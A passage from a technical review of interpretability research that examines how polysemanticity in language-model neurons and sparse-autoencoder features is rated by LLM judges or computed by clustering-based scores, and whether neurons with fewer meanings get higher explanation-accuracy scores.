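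A rater can distinguish these neurons only with examples that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive, such as a dinner party or a court hearing. If most social situations leave the neuron inactive, the umbrella phrase is wrong. Wang and colleagues' prompt contains inactive tokens, but only within excerpts where the feature activates somewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024) reports that inactive cases of this kind are common. For example, a feature that seems to be about flowers might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The same notes propose a test of monosemanticity that doesn't use ratings, in which Anthropic's model Claude sees the top examples of two features and predicts which feature a new example activates.

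The prompt in *From Weights to Concepts* probably leads raters to score umbrella phrases higher, because it includes an instruction to look for indirect relationships and allows abstract themes. One of its worked examples lists the colour red, a poppy, an apple and a Ferrari, gives the theme as "red objects", and scores it 5. That score is reasonable for this list because "color red" has the largest weight. But suppose a neuron responds to poppies and Ferraris and doesn't respond to red lights or red paint. If an explainer called it a neuron for red objects, a rater following this example would also give it a 5.

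Language models sometimes give a more general description than a person would. For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person labelled 15 categories of reasoning steps without seeing a language model's labels for them. The labels matched exactly in eight cases and partly in six. In some of the partial matches, the person described the content, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the model described the kind of thinking. The paper prefers the model's labels for its purposes, but when counting meanings, a more general label makes it easier to fit unrelated examples under one heading.

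### Abstract concepts can be single concepts

Suppose a neuron activates on irony. Its examples might come from film reviews, political speeches and text messages, and share hardly any words, but the neuron has one abstract meaning. A good rater would give it a 4 or a 5 for complexity and a 5 for activation consistency. By contrast, a neuron that activates on opening brackets and on the word "dog" has two very simple meanings.

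This is why it's useful to have two scales, but they aren't fully independent. The complexity scale assumes the unit has a theme, and its top score requires one. If a unit activates on many unrelated things, a rater who must return a number could give it a 5 for the varied contexts or a 1 for the lack of structure, and neither score would mean much. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely gave a 5 for complexity in their experiment, and they left that score out of their chart.

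Abstract concepts are also harder to recognise from short excerpts. Irony often depends on what somebody said a paragraph earlier, and a 17-token excerpt may contain only the punchline. Barez and colleagues note more generally that deciding whether a concept is present can require additional context. A rater who sees ten punchlines about different subjects might report no pattern, which would make a neuron that responds to irony look polysemantic. The same could happen with a concept that is coherent for the network but has no ordinary name. Low consistency ratings may therefore be more reliable for simple units than for complex ones, which could be tested by repeating the ratings with longer excerpts.

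### How reliable are the raters?

There is little evidence on the reliability of the ratings that bear most directly on polysemanticity. Wang and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4o's scores against human ratings, another model's ratings or a second run. Anthropic doesn't report in its notes how often two of its human raters agreed about a feature. *From Weights to Concepts* presents GPT-5-mini's scores without comparing them with those of any other rater.

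*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a human verification of GPT-4o's reliability. GPT-4o rated 100 features from each of several kinds of SAE for activation consistency. The paper's own method averaged 4.44, against 4.25 for the next best. Anthropic had warned that a couple of unintelligible features can greatly affect such averages. Five features scoring 1 instead of 5 would lower a 100-feature average by 0.20, about the size of this gap. But the new method came first at every sparsity setting tested, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

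There is more evidence on related judgements, often reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted SAE features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. Kappa was 0.81 overall but 0.58 for the leftover category, which includes uninterpretable features.

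*Base Models Know How to Reason* shows a similar drop. Its language-model judges rated whether categories of reasoning steps were consistent, complete and independent of each other. Their agreement with people, measured by kappa or correlation depending on the judge, was between 0.45 and 0.52, but rose to a kappa of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.92 on well-defined categories. The paper used 400 human annotations in total to check all its judges. If polysemanticity ratings behave the same way, they will be most reliable for units that are obviously polysemantic or obviously not, and least reliable for vague and borderline units, where they would be most useful.

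Models can also be more lenient than people. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and three psychologists independently judged whether 723 candidate SAE features were valid. The model accepted 286, and the psychologists, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 138. Both accepted 103. The model therefore accepted three quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they rejected nearly two thirds of the features it accepted. These figures imply a kappa of only about 0.31. Leniency matters a lot for a claim such as "80 percent of these features are monosemantic", but less for ranking units with a single rater, as long as the rater is equally lenient towards all of them.

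Different models don't always agree either. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judges of explanations for 250 SAE features. They made the same pass-or-fail decision 87 percent of the time on a score for the features' effect on the model's output, and 80 percent of the time on another score, called the functional score. The paper also had two people rate 40 features. On the functional score, one person's pass decisions matched the system's for 95 percent of the features and the other's for 92.5 percent. That's encouraging, but the sample is small, and the raters judged whether explanations were plausible, not how many meanings a feature had.

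High agreement can also come from the choice of cases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used Llama-3-70B to check a computed test of whether a feature's tokens share a meaning, and reports substantial to near-perfect agreement. For each layer, the comparison used 1,000 features that passed all three of the test's criteria and 1,000 that failed all three, leaving out every feature with mixed results. It also compared a model with a formula, so it doesn't show that people would agree with either.

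We know least about how much ratings vary between repeated runs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a unit near the boundary between two scores could get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. Rating each unit several times, with the excerpts in a different order each time, would measure this variation. Random error in the ratings tends to pull their correlation with simulation scores towards zero.

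## How is polysemanticity measured without asking for a rating?

Polysemanticity can be computed instead of rated. An embedding model turns a neuron's examples, or sentences about them, into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups. A formula then calculates a score from the groups. Dreyer and colleagues compute such a score for vision networks in their SemanticLens method. Gupta and Kumar (2025) propose another in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) compares written labels for groups of text, and *NeuronScope* counts groups of statements about when a neuron activates.

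The scores don't all run in the same direction:

| Measure | What it clusters | Clusters | Result | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | Image crops | 2 | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two cluster directions | More polysemantic |
| Polysemanticity Index | Image patches | 2 to 5 | Product of three calibrated scores | More polysemantic |
| PRISM | Text excerpts | 5 | Average cosine similarity of the five cluster labels | Less polysemantic |
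| NeuronScope | Conditions taken from draft explanations | As many as the algorithm finds | Number of clusters | More polysemantic |

### The angle between two groups of images

SemanticLens starts from a quantity called clarity, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors in a set. For n vectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ:

clarity = Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

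To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron's examples into two clusters, add up the vectors in each cluster to get its direction, and subtract the clarity of these directions from 1. Two directions make only one pair, so this simplifies to:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2)

The score is 0 if the clusters point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

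Suppose a neuron's top examples are two cats and two cars, and the embedding has only two dimensions (real ones have hundreds):

- cats: (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), which add up to (1.96, 0.28)
- cars: (0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.28, 1.96)

Multiplying the sums coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 1.10. Each sum has a squared length of 3.92, so the cosine is 1.10 / 3.92 = 0.28, and the polysemanticity score is 0.72. If the neuron responded only to cats, and the two cats were its only examples, each cat would form its own cluster and the score would be 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

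The cosine ignores the length of the sums, so cluster size doesn't affect the score. With 18 cats and 2 cars, the score would still be 0.72, although the clarity of the 20 examples would be 0.85, compared with 0.61 for an even split. The formula is therefore good at detecting a rare second meaning, but two stray images can also make a neuron look polysemantic. The score also doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. Three meanings at right angles to each other score 1, the same as two, because one of the two clusters has to contain two of the meanings and is still at right angles to the other cluster.

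Dreyer and colleagues compared the score with the judgements of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a neuron's 20 top-activating crops and answered whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. "One" counted as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "none" as 0.5. Some sets were controls that showed images from either one clear neuron or a mixture of two. The team discarded results from participants who often got these wrong, which left 85 of 108 results. The team reports correlations with human judgements above 0.74 across its interpretability measures. The polysemanticity formula matched people's answers better than clarity alone did.

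This is the strongest validation of the four. It shows the score matches people's impression of a neuron's top 20 crops, which may differ from how many meanings the neuron has over its whole range. Because "two" and "three or more" both counted as 1, the study also couldn't show whether the score rises with the number of meanings.

### Checking the groups against chance

A clustering algorithm told to find two groups will find them even in random data. Gupta and Kumar try to correct for this. They study channels, the equivalent of neurons in a convolutional vision network, in two of the later stages of ResNet-50. For each channel, they embed the 50 image patches that activate it most with CLIP, sort them into two to five clusters, and calculate three scores:

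- *S* measures how well the clusters separate. If a is a patch's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch scores (b − a) / max(a, b). S is the average over all patches, for whichever number of clusters makes it highest.
- *Q* measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's class labels, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match.
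- *D* measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the phrase that fits the cluster best and the runner-up, averaged over clusters.

They then calculate each score 20 more times under conditions meant to represent chance, and use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these results to calibrate the original. For S:

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ) / σ

The Polysemanticity Index is the product of three calibrated scores, Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂. Each score is 0.5 at chance and approaches 1 far above it. A channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. A channel two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.68, which drops to 0.39 if Q falls to chance while the other two stay the same.

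The index separated real channels in the last stage from randomised data with an AUROC of 0.987. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level. But monosemantic neurons aren't random either, so this result doesn't show that the index separates them from polysemantic ones. Gupta and Kumar don't report a comparison with human judgements.

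The calibration of S also has a problem. The paper says that its chance condition rotates all the embeddings together, but it also notes that rotation leaves every distance unchanged. S should therefore stay the same, and Ŝ should be about 0.5 for every channel. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 1.000 for Ŝ. The calculation presumably differs from the description, and the calibrated value is hard to interpret without knowing how.

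D has a different weakness. It doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so it can be high even if two clusters both clearly match "dog". The phrases also come from 267 names and concepts, each in six wordings. If the wordings count separately, the runner-up may often be the same concept reworded, and the gap will be small however clear the cluster is.

The index behaves as intended in one of the paper's examples. A channel whose patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage scored high, and a channel for dog faces scored lower. Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into images to test whether the clusters affect a channel's activation. In 10 high-scoring channels, replacing an image's most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average. Patches from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They interpret this as evidence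 that the clusters cause activation, but the decrease is puzzling because a channel that responds to both meanings should activate strongly for patches from either cluster.

The index was also higher in the last stage of the network than in the one before. This may be partly because Q and D both favour groups that match object classes or have clear names. Textures are more typical of the earlier stage, and a channel that responds to two unrelated textures would tend to score lower.

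### Comparing what a language model writes

PRISM takes excerpts of 512 tokens and ranks them by the neuron's average activation over the whole excerpt. It samples 1,000 excerpts evenly from the top 1 percent, embeds them and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short label. The labels become vectors l₁ to l₅, and the score is their average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

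PRISM score = Σ cos(lᵢ, lⱼ) / 10, summed over i < j

Similar labels give a high score, so a high score indicates monosemanticity, even though the paper calls it a "polysemanticity score". At one point the paper reverses this and describes similar clusters as having a low polysemanticity score.

Suppose labels for the same meaning have a cosine of 0.9, and labels for unrelated meanings have a cosine of 0.3. A neuron with one meaning scores 0.9, and a neuron with five unrelated meanings scores 0.3. If three labels are about months and two are about chess, four of the ten pairs match, so the score is (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.54. If the algorithm had made four month clusters and one chess cluster, the same neuron would score 0.66.

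As a baseline for unrelated descriptions, the PRISM team gave each neuron or SAE feature five descriptions taken at random from other neurons or features. In most models, the real descriptions were clearly more alike than the random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were often nearly as dissimilar as the random ones. The paper takes this to mean that Llama's neurons probably have more diverse descriptions. The descriptions could also be poor, since text written to fit the average Llama description hardly activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. Descriptions that don't fit the neuron would also look unrelated to each other.

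The human check covered only six neurons or features. One co-author, who hadn't seen the model's labels, wrote their own labels for the clusters and rated how consistent each set was. The paper describes the correlation between these ratings and the computed scores as high, but with six cases, even a correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.98. The co-author also used PRISM's clusters, so the check couldn't test whether the clustering was sensible.

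*NeuronScope* instead starts from draft explanations of a neuron. GPT-4o splits these into conditions, each a complete sentence about one thing that activates the neuron. An OpenAI embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, HDBSCAN clusters them by density, and the number of clusters is the measure of polysemanticity. Across the layers tested, the average ranged from 4.5 to 5.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.2 to 2.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The team analysed only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so these averages aren't estimates for typical neurons.

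Both methods therefore find unusually varied descriptions for Llama's neurons. This could reflect a real difference between the models, but both methods rely on a language model's descriptions of strongly activating text. If Llama's neurons are simply harder to describe, both methods could give the same misleading result.

The evidence that *NeuronScope* counts meanings correctly consists of individual cases, and some of them suggest overcounting. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, it finds six:

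- the symbol # on its own, or oddly placed braces, in code
- the plus sign, especially where it marks added lines
- # at the start of a Python comment
- faulty code
- unfinished code
- the beginning of a comment line

Three of these six explanations overlap, and a person might put all six under "code". The first draft explanation, about words such as "calculate" and "compute", is the best candidate for a separate meaning, but it isn't in the final list. Another neuron gets three explanations, the last of which includes the other two: the town name Rolla, towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world.

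### What the settings change

The embedding model determines what counts as different. SemanticLens can use CLIP, but its default for this score is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, so similarity in its space may depend more on appearance than on what people would call the objects. The embedding also affects the scale of the scores. Dreyer and colleagues trained several image classifiers, and the average polysemanticity of a model's neurons was usually between 0.78 and 0.92. These values mean that the two clusters tended to lie close to right angles in DINOv2's space, not that nearly all the neurons had unrelated meanings. If another model gave unrelated images a cosine of 0.5, a neuron for cats and cars would score only about 0.5. Comparing neurons within the same embedding is therefore safer than relying on absolute values.

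Even the ranking of neurons can change. Gupta and Kumar recalculated D for 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.21.

PRISM embeds whole text excerpts, but a neuron may respond to a single word in each. A neuron for the word "because" would activate in recipes, court rulings and football reports, and PRISM would probably cluster these excerpts by subject. The marked tokens should help Gemini notice the shared word, but the PRISM paper reports that Gemini tends to add context to its labels where the human annotator named only the concept. The added context would make the labels less alike.

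The algorithm always returns five clusters, which creates a related problem. If a neuron has only one meaning, the algorithm splits it into near-duplicates. This does little harm when the labels are nearly identical, as in one of the paper's examples, where the clusters are about units of time and almost every label mentions them. But if the labels for such a neuron were "opening hours", "race times", "prison sentences", "cooking times" and "historical periods", with an average cosine of 0.5, the neuron would look slightly more polysemantic than the one for months and chess, which scored 0.54. If a neuron has more than five meanings, some of them must share a cluster and a label. The PRISM paper leaves varying the number of clusters to future work.

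Letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters helps only partly. Gupta and Kumar's procedure usually chose two or three clusters, but it can't choose just one. In *NeuronScope*, HDBSCAN needs at least two conditions to form a cluster, so a meaning that the drafts mention only once may disappear, while one that GPT-4o describes in several ways may count more than once.

Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that a score based on a neuron's top patches may miss meanings that activate the neuron only moderately. Rankings based on the top 40 patches also correlated at only about 0.42 with rankings based on the top 50, so the index is not yet a reliable way to rank individual neurons.

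PRISM's 1,000 excerpts cover a wider range, but its averaging favours neurons that are active throughout an excerpt. A single activation of 10 among 511 zeros averages 0.02, so that excerpt ranks below one with an activation of 0.1 on every token. In GPT-2 XL, labels from the top quarter of excerpts were about as accurate as labels from the top 1 percent, and labels from lower ranges were worse. Sampling the whole top quarter would therefore be reasonable, at least for that model. The paper doesn't report how this changes the polysemanticity score.

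### When a rating would disagree

A rater who reads all the examples together can notice something they share even when their subjects differ, which none of the computed measures quite does. A good rater would call the neuron for irony monosemantic, even though its examples include both film reviews and political speeches. An embedding that mostly reflects subject matter would put the reviews and speeches in separate groups, and a SemanticLens-style score would be high. PRISM's result would depend on the labels. Gemini is given one cluster at a time, so it might label one "film criticism" and another "political speeches", with no way to detect that both are ironic.

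The methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs but to no other animals, the cat and dog embeddings are probably close, so SemanticLens would give it a fairly low polysemanticity score. *NeuronScope* might count two meanings. A rater could call it a neuron for pets or, looking more carefully, notice that rabbits and hamsters never appear.

The number of examples matters more than the method for detecting a rare second meaning. A rater with ten excerpts can easily miss a meaning that accounts for 10 percent of a neuron's activations, but a fair sample of 1,000 excerpts would contain about 100 examples of it. PRISM could still miss the meaning if the clustering algorithm spread those examples over several clusters, because Gemini reads only the top 20 excerpts from each cluster.

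Neurons with no pattern show that a "high" score means different things on different measures. If a neuron's examples have nothing in common, their embeddings point in many directions, and two clusters of them may well be nearly at right angles. SemanticLens could then give the neuron about the same score as one with two clear meanings. A rater would give it the lowest consistency score, but might also give a low score to the neuron with two clear meanings. Of these measures, only the Polysemanticity Index is designed to separate the two kinds of neuron. It requires distinct groups that someone could name, so a neuron that responds to everything does not count as polysemantic.

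## Do neurons with fewer meanings get higher accuracy scores?

Neurons with fewer meanings probably do get higher accuracy scores, but the evidence is indirect. No published study seems to have compared a language model's ratings of how polysemantic neurons are with the same neurons' simulation scores, with or without controls for layer and activation frequency.

The study wouldn't be difficult. OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons are public, and Chen worked with 400 neurons that already had explanations and simulation scores. A sample of that size would detect a correlation as weak as 0.14 about four times out of five. The study should compare neurons in the same layer, because scores fall in later layers. Those neurons should also activate about equally often, because frequency affects whether a second meaning appears in the scoring text.

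*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which concerns explanations of SAE features, includes a prompt that produces approximate measures of both polysemanticity and accuracy. A language model rates from 1 to 5 whether an explanation gives one clear, specific, monosemantic account of a feature, so a high rating means *less* polysemantic. It also marks which of the feature's examples the explanation covers, and the share covered is a rough measure of accuracy. The model makes both judgements in a single answer, so one could easily influence the other. An explanation that lists several different meanings gets a low rating "even when each individual example matches one listed word", so a polysemantic feature's explanation could be accurate despite its low rating.

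Researchers sometimes assume that neurons with fewer meanings get higher accuracy scores instead of testing it. GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in only 5,203 of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, which Chan cites as an example of polysemanticity. But a neuron with a single meaning could also score poorly if its explanation were too broad. Zhang and Wang treat an explanation's success at predicting a feature as evidence that the feature is monosemantic, though they warn that this evidence depends on the explainer and the evaluator. That may be sensible in practice, but if monosemanticity is measured by accuracy, the measure can't show whether monosemantic units are easier to predict.

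The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a manual check of the first 50 features from an SAE for Gemma 2, in which 38 percent of the explanations failed. It also reports weak evidence that the features themselves may limit explanation quality, and names splitting, absorption and polysemanticity as possible faults. Splitting means several features divide up one concept, and absorption means a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases. Either can worsen the explanation of a feature that has only one meaning.

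### Do a unit's examples belong together?

The closest evidence on individual units comes from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which ran an intruder test on 56 SAE features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. A judge sees five short excerpts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't without seeing an explanation of the feature. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves and averaged 65 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84.

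Extra meanings should make the test harder, even though it doesn't count them. A hypothetical judge who recognises every meaning, but doesn't know which ones belong to the feature, can easily find the intruder if the feature has one meaning, because the other four excerpts match. If the feature has two equally common meanings, its four excerpts split three to one half of the time. Two excerpts then match nothing else, and the judge has to guess between them. Otherwise, the intruder is the only excerpt without a match, so the judge's overall accuracy is 75 percent. With five equally common meanings, it drops to 40 percent.

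Paulo and Belrose compared intruder accuracy with how well explanations of the same features did on fuzzing and detection. They also tried a computed measure, which uses a small embedding model to check whether a feature's examples lie closer to each other than to other text. For all three measures of coherence, higher values suggest *less* polysemanticity. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Measure of coherence | With fuzzing | With detection |
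|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, language model | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Intruder test, human | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Example embeddings | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Every correlation is positive, so features whose examples belong together tend to have more accurate explanations. The human results make it unlikely that this relation comes only from using language models as judges. With 56 features, the correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value between about 0.59 and 0.84.

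It's less clear that the number of meanings is responsible. A feature with one vague theme could get 75 percent on the intruder test as easily as a feature with two clear ones. The test can also miss a second meaning, because all four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. If one meaning activates the feature strongly and another weakly, each test may contain only one of them. In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the range. Llama 3.1 70B identified that excerpt up to 51 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off, though the excerpts could differ in degree (mild and severe weather, say) or in meaning.

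Another flaw works in the other direction. The intruder has marks on random tokens, while the other four excerpts have marks on the tokens that activate the feature. A judge may pick out the intruder because its marks look arbitrary, even if the other four excerpts have nothing in common.

Fuzzing and detection scores are not simulation scores either. For a separate set of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing and simulation scores, which rose to 0.75 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the simulator. This correlation can't be chained with the intruder results to infer a third. Even if all three quantities came from the same features, two correlations of 0.75 would guarantee only that the third is above 0.12. It is probably much higher, but nobody has measured it.

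For ordinary neurons, different accuracy tests may be even more weakly related. Huang and colleagues scored 300 neuron explanations by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed activations, and found a correlation of −0.1 with the GPT-4 simulation score. They had chosen explanations that already scored near the top, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores vary so little. Still, a result from one test on SAE features may not hold for another test on neurons.

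### Concept counts in three models

*NeuronScope* reports both a number of meanings and a simulation score for neurons, although only as averages for each layer. The simulator is a fine-tuned Llama model. The method later refines its explanations, but these are the figures before it does so, with the number of concepts per neuron first and the score second:

| Model | First layer tested | Second | Third | Last |
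|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 / 0.453 | 5.53 / 0.334 | 4.70 / 0.464 | 4.48 / 0.364 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.48 / 0.600 | 2.49 / 0.539 | 2.22 / 0.517 | 2.32 / 0.452 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.29 / 0.489 | 2.37 / 0.469 | 2.26 / 0.461 | 2.42 / 0.475 |

Llama and Gemma fit the expected pattern, in which neurons with fewer concepts score higher. Llama's neurons have about twice as many concepts as Gemma's, and their average score is 0.40, compared with 0.53 for Gemma's. Across all twelve layers, the correlation between the number of concepts and the score is −0.67.

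Almost all of this correlation comes from the difference between Llama and the other two models. If you subtract each model's averages, so that only differences between layers of the same model remain, the correlation shrinks to −0.13. In Llama, the layer with the most concepts has the lowest score, but the layer with the fewest has the second lowest. In Gemma, the two earlier layers have more concepts than the two later ones but also higher scores. Qwen's figures barely change from layer to layer. Four layers per model are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and layer averages could hide a relation between concept count and score among the neurons within a layer.

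Model size could also explain the difference between models. Bills and colleagues found that simulation scores fall as models get larger, and the same pattern appears here. Gemma has about 2 billion parameters and an average score of 0.53, Qwen has 4 billion and scores 0.47, and Llama has 8 billion and scores 0.40. The number of concepts fits the scores less well, since Qwen's neurons have slightly fewer concepts than Gemma's but lower scores. Three models are too few to show which factor matters, and they also differ in training data, tokeniser and the depth of the layers tested.

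It's also unclear what each score refers to. *NeuronScope* calls its scores "neuron-level", but it defines the score for a single explanation, writes a separate explanation for each cluster of meanings, and gives no explicit rule for combining their scores. Suppose a neuron has five equally common meanings and a perfect explanation of each. If each explanation were scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activations on all of the text, each would score about 0.45, and so would their average. For a neuron with two such meanings, the average would be about 0.71. But if each explanation were scored only on text from its own cluster, all of them could score 1.

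Under the first rule, a neuron with more concepts would score lower even if its explanations were perfect, so the scoring rule itself could account for part of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Under the second rule, the gap would mean that the individual meanings of Llama's neurons are harder to describe or simulate, which is not what most readers would conclude from the table.

### PRISM's results go the other way

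*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares two kinds of neurons with two kinds of SAE features, using about 60 units of each kind. The features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, look the most monosemantic, because the five descriptions of each feature are the most alike. Yet these descriptions do worst in PRISM's test of accuracy. Llama's neurons have descriptions almost as varied as random ones, and they do better:

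| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The numbers are AUCs, the same measure as the AUROC in Gupta and Kumar's work. For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes ten texts that include the concept. The PRISM team then runs these texts and 1,000 random ones through the model and averages the unit's activation over each text. Each concept text is paired with each random text, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the concept text has the higher average. If two concept texts had averages of 0.4 and 0.1, and three random texts had 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, the concept text would have the higher average in four of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. A useless description should get about 0.5.

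PRISM's AUC tests whether a description is right, but it isn't a simulation score, because no model predicts the unit's activations and only the order of whole-text averages matters. More importantly for polysemanticity, the AUC barely penalises a description for leaving out other meanings. If a neuron has five meanings and PRISM describes each of them correctly, all five descriptions can have an AUC close to 1, unless the other meanings are common in the random texts. A simulation test on ordinary text would penalise each description for leaving out the other four, which is the main reason to expect polysemantic neurons to have lower simulation scores.

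Taking the best of five scores also favours units with varied descriptions, because five near-identical descriptions give a unit little more than one chance to score well. When the PRISM team gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still had an average AUC of 0.65, not far below Llama's 0.71. But taking the best of five can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-2 XL's neurons also have the highest average across all five descriptions, and the Gemma Scope features still have the lowest.

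The average of 0.43 for Gemma Scope is strange, because guessing would score 0.5. One possible cause is the treatment of ties. When a concept text and a random text have the same average activation, PRISM's formula counts the pair as 0, whereas the usual AUC counts it as half. Neurons rarely tie, but an SAE feature can be completely inactive on many texts, which then tie at exactly zero. Suppose a feature is active in six of the ten concept texts and in none of the random ones. The usual AUC would be 0.8, but PRISM's formula gives 0.6. With a useless description and a feature that is inactive on 60 percent of all texts, the formula gives 0.32 instead of 0.5. If PRISM's calculations follow the formula as written, SAE features are at a disadvantage unrelated to how many meanings they have.

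PRISM also measures accuracy with a score based on the gap between the average activations on the two sets of text. On this measure, Gemma Scope's features score higher than GPT-2 XL's neurons, 5.26 against 2.98 for the best description. The standard deviation for Gemma Scope is 18.51, so this ranking isn't reliable either, but it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the AUCs.

A low AUC also casts doubt on the polysemanticity score. If Gemini gives all five clusters of a feature the same mistaken description, PRISM will count the feature as monosemantic. So the Gemma Scope features could each have one meaning that the descriptions fail to capture, or several meanings that Gemini gave similar but inaccurate descriptions.

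As with *NeuronScope*, comparing layers within each model doesn't reveal a relation. In most of the models, the AUC is highest in the middle layer, while the polysemanticity scores show no consistent trend with depth. Since PRISM produces both numbers for every unit, a correlation within each group of 60 would be more informative than either comparison. It would avoid mixing neurons with SAE features, though it still wouldn't measure simulation accuracy.

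### Neurons with one meaning aren't equally predictable

Even a clear correlation between monosemanticity ratings and simulation scores could arise because some neurons respond to a single word. A neuron that activates on "because" is easy to describe, and a simulator given the description can find every occurrence. The neuron would also get a good monosemanticity rating. But its high simulation score comes from its simple trigger, and a neuron with one complicated meaning might score no better than a polysemantic one.

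A few such neurons can produce a large difference between groups. Suppose a rater calls 500 neurons monosemantic and 500 polysemantic. If 100 of the monosemantic neurons respond to a single word and score 0.8, while all the other neurons in both groups average 0.15, the monosemantic group averages 0.28, nearly twice the polysemantic group's 0.15. Yet the monosemantic neurons that respond to more than one word score no higher than the polysemantic ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare neurons whose meanings are about equally complex, perhaps using Anthropic's complexity scale.

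Single-word neurons can also hide a real relation if the measure of polysemanticity misclassifies them. A neuron that responds to "bank" in every sense of the word is just as easy to predict as the one for "because", but some measures count the senses as separate meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports a correction for this in GPT-2. The correction removes 6.5 percent of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4 percent averaged over layers, which the paper describes as a conservative estimate. Without the correction, these neurons would raise the average simulation score of the polysemantic group.

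Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL may be a similar case. OpenAI listed it as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, and PRISM classes it as highly polysemantic. The neuron may respond mostly to "a" and "an", which appear in text on almost any subject. That would make it easy to simulate, whether it is monosemantic or polysemantic.

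At the other extreme, some units have one meaning that people can recognise but can't easily put into words. Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a short verbal description. They consider a feature interpretable if someone can look at examples and tell which new text would activate it. A person might do this for a certain tone of voice, or for a grammatical construction they use every day but couldn't define. A unit like this would do well on the intruder test but still get a poor simulation score, because the simulator is given only the description.

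Some descriptions are adequate as labels but too general to predict anything precisely. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) point out in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that explanations of SAE features tend to be too broad. A related problem, identified by McCann (2026) in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, is that many different features can have the same explanation. A simulator given the same explanation for two features should make the same predictions for both, so it can't be right about both if they activate on different tokens.

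Giving several features the same explanation can lower scores as much as polysemanticity does. If two features' activations are uncorrelated on the scoring text, a single set of predictions can't have a correlation above 0.71 with both of them. For ten uncorrelated features, the limit is 0.32. The limits are almost the same for a neuron with two or ten equally common meanings when the explanation gives only one. Ten monosemantic features that share the label "legal language" could therefore score as badly as one neuron with ten unrelated meanings.

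## Does separating the meanings make prediction more accurate?

If several meanings make a neuron hard to predict, separating them should help. Some researchers keep the neuron and describe each of its meanings separately, while others replace it with units that have fewer meanings each. Prediction scores usually go up, but most of these experiments also change something besides the number of meanings, so it is hard to tell what causes the gain.

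### Five descriptions instead of one

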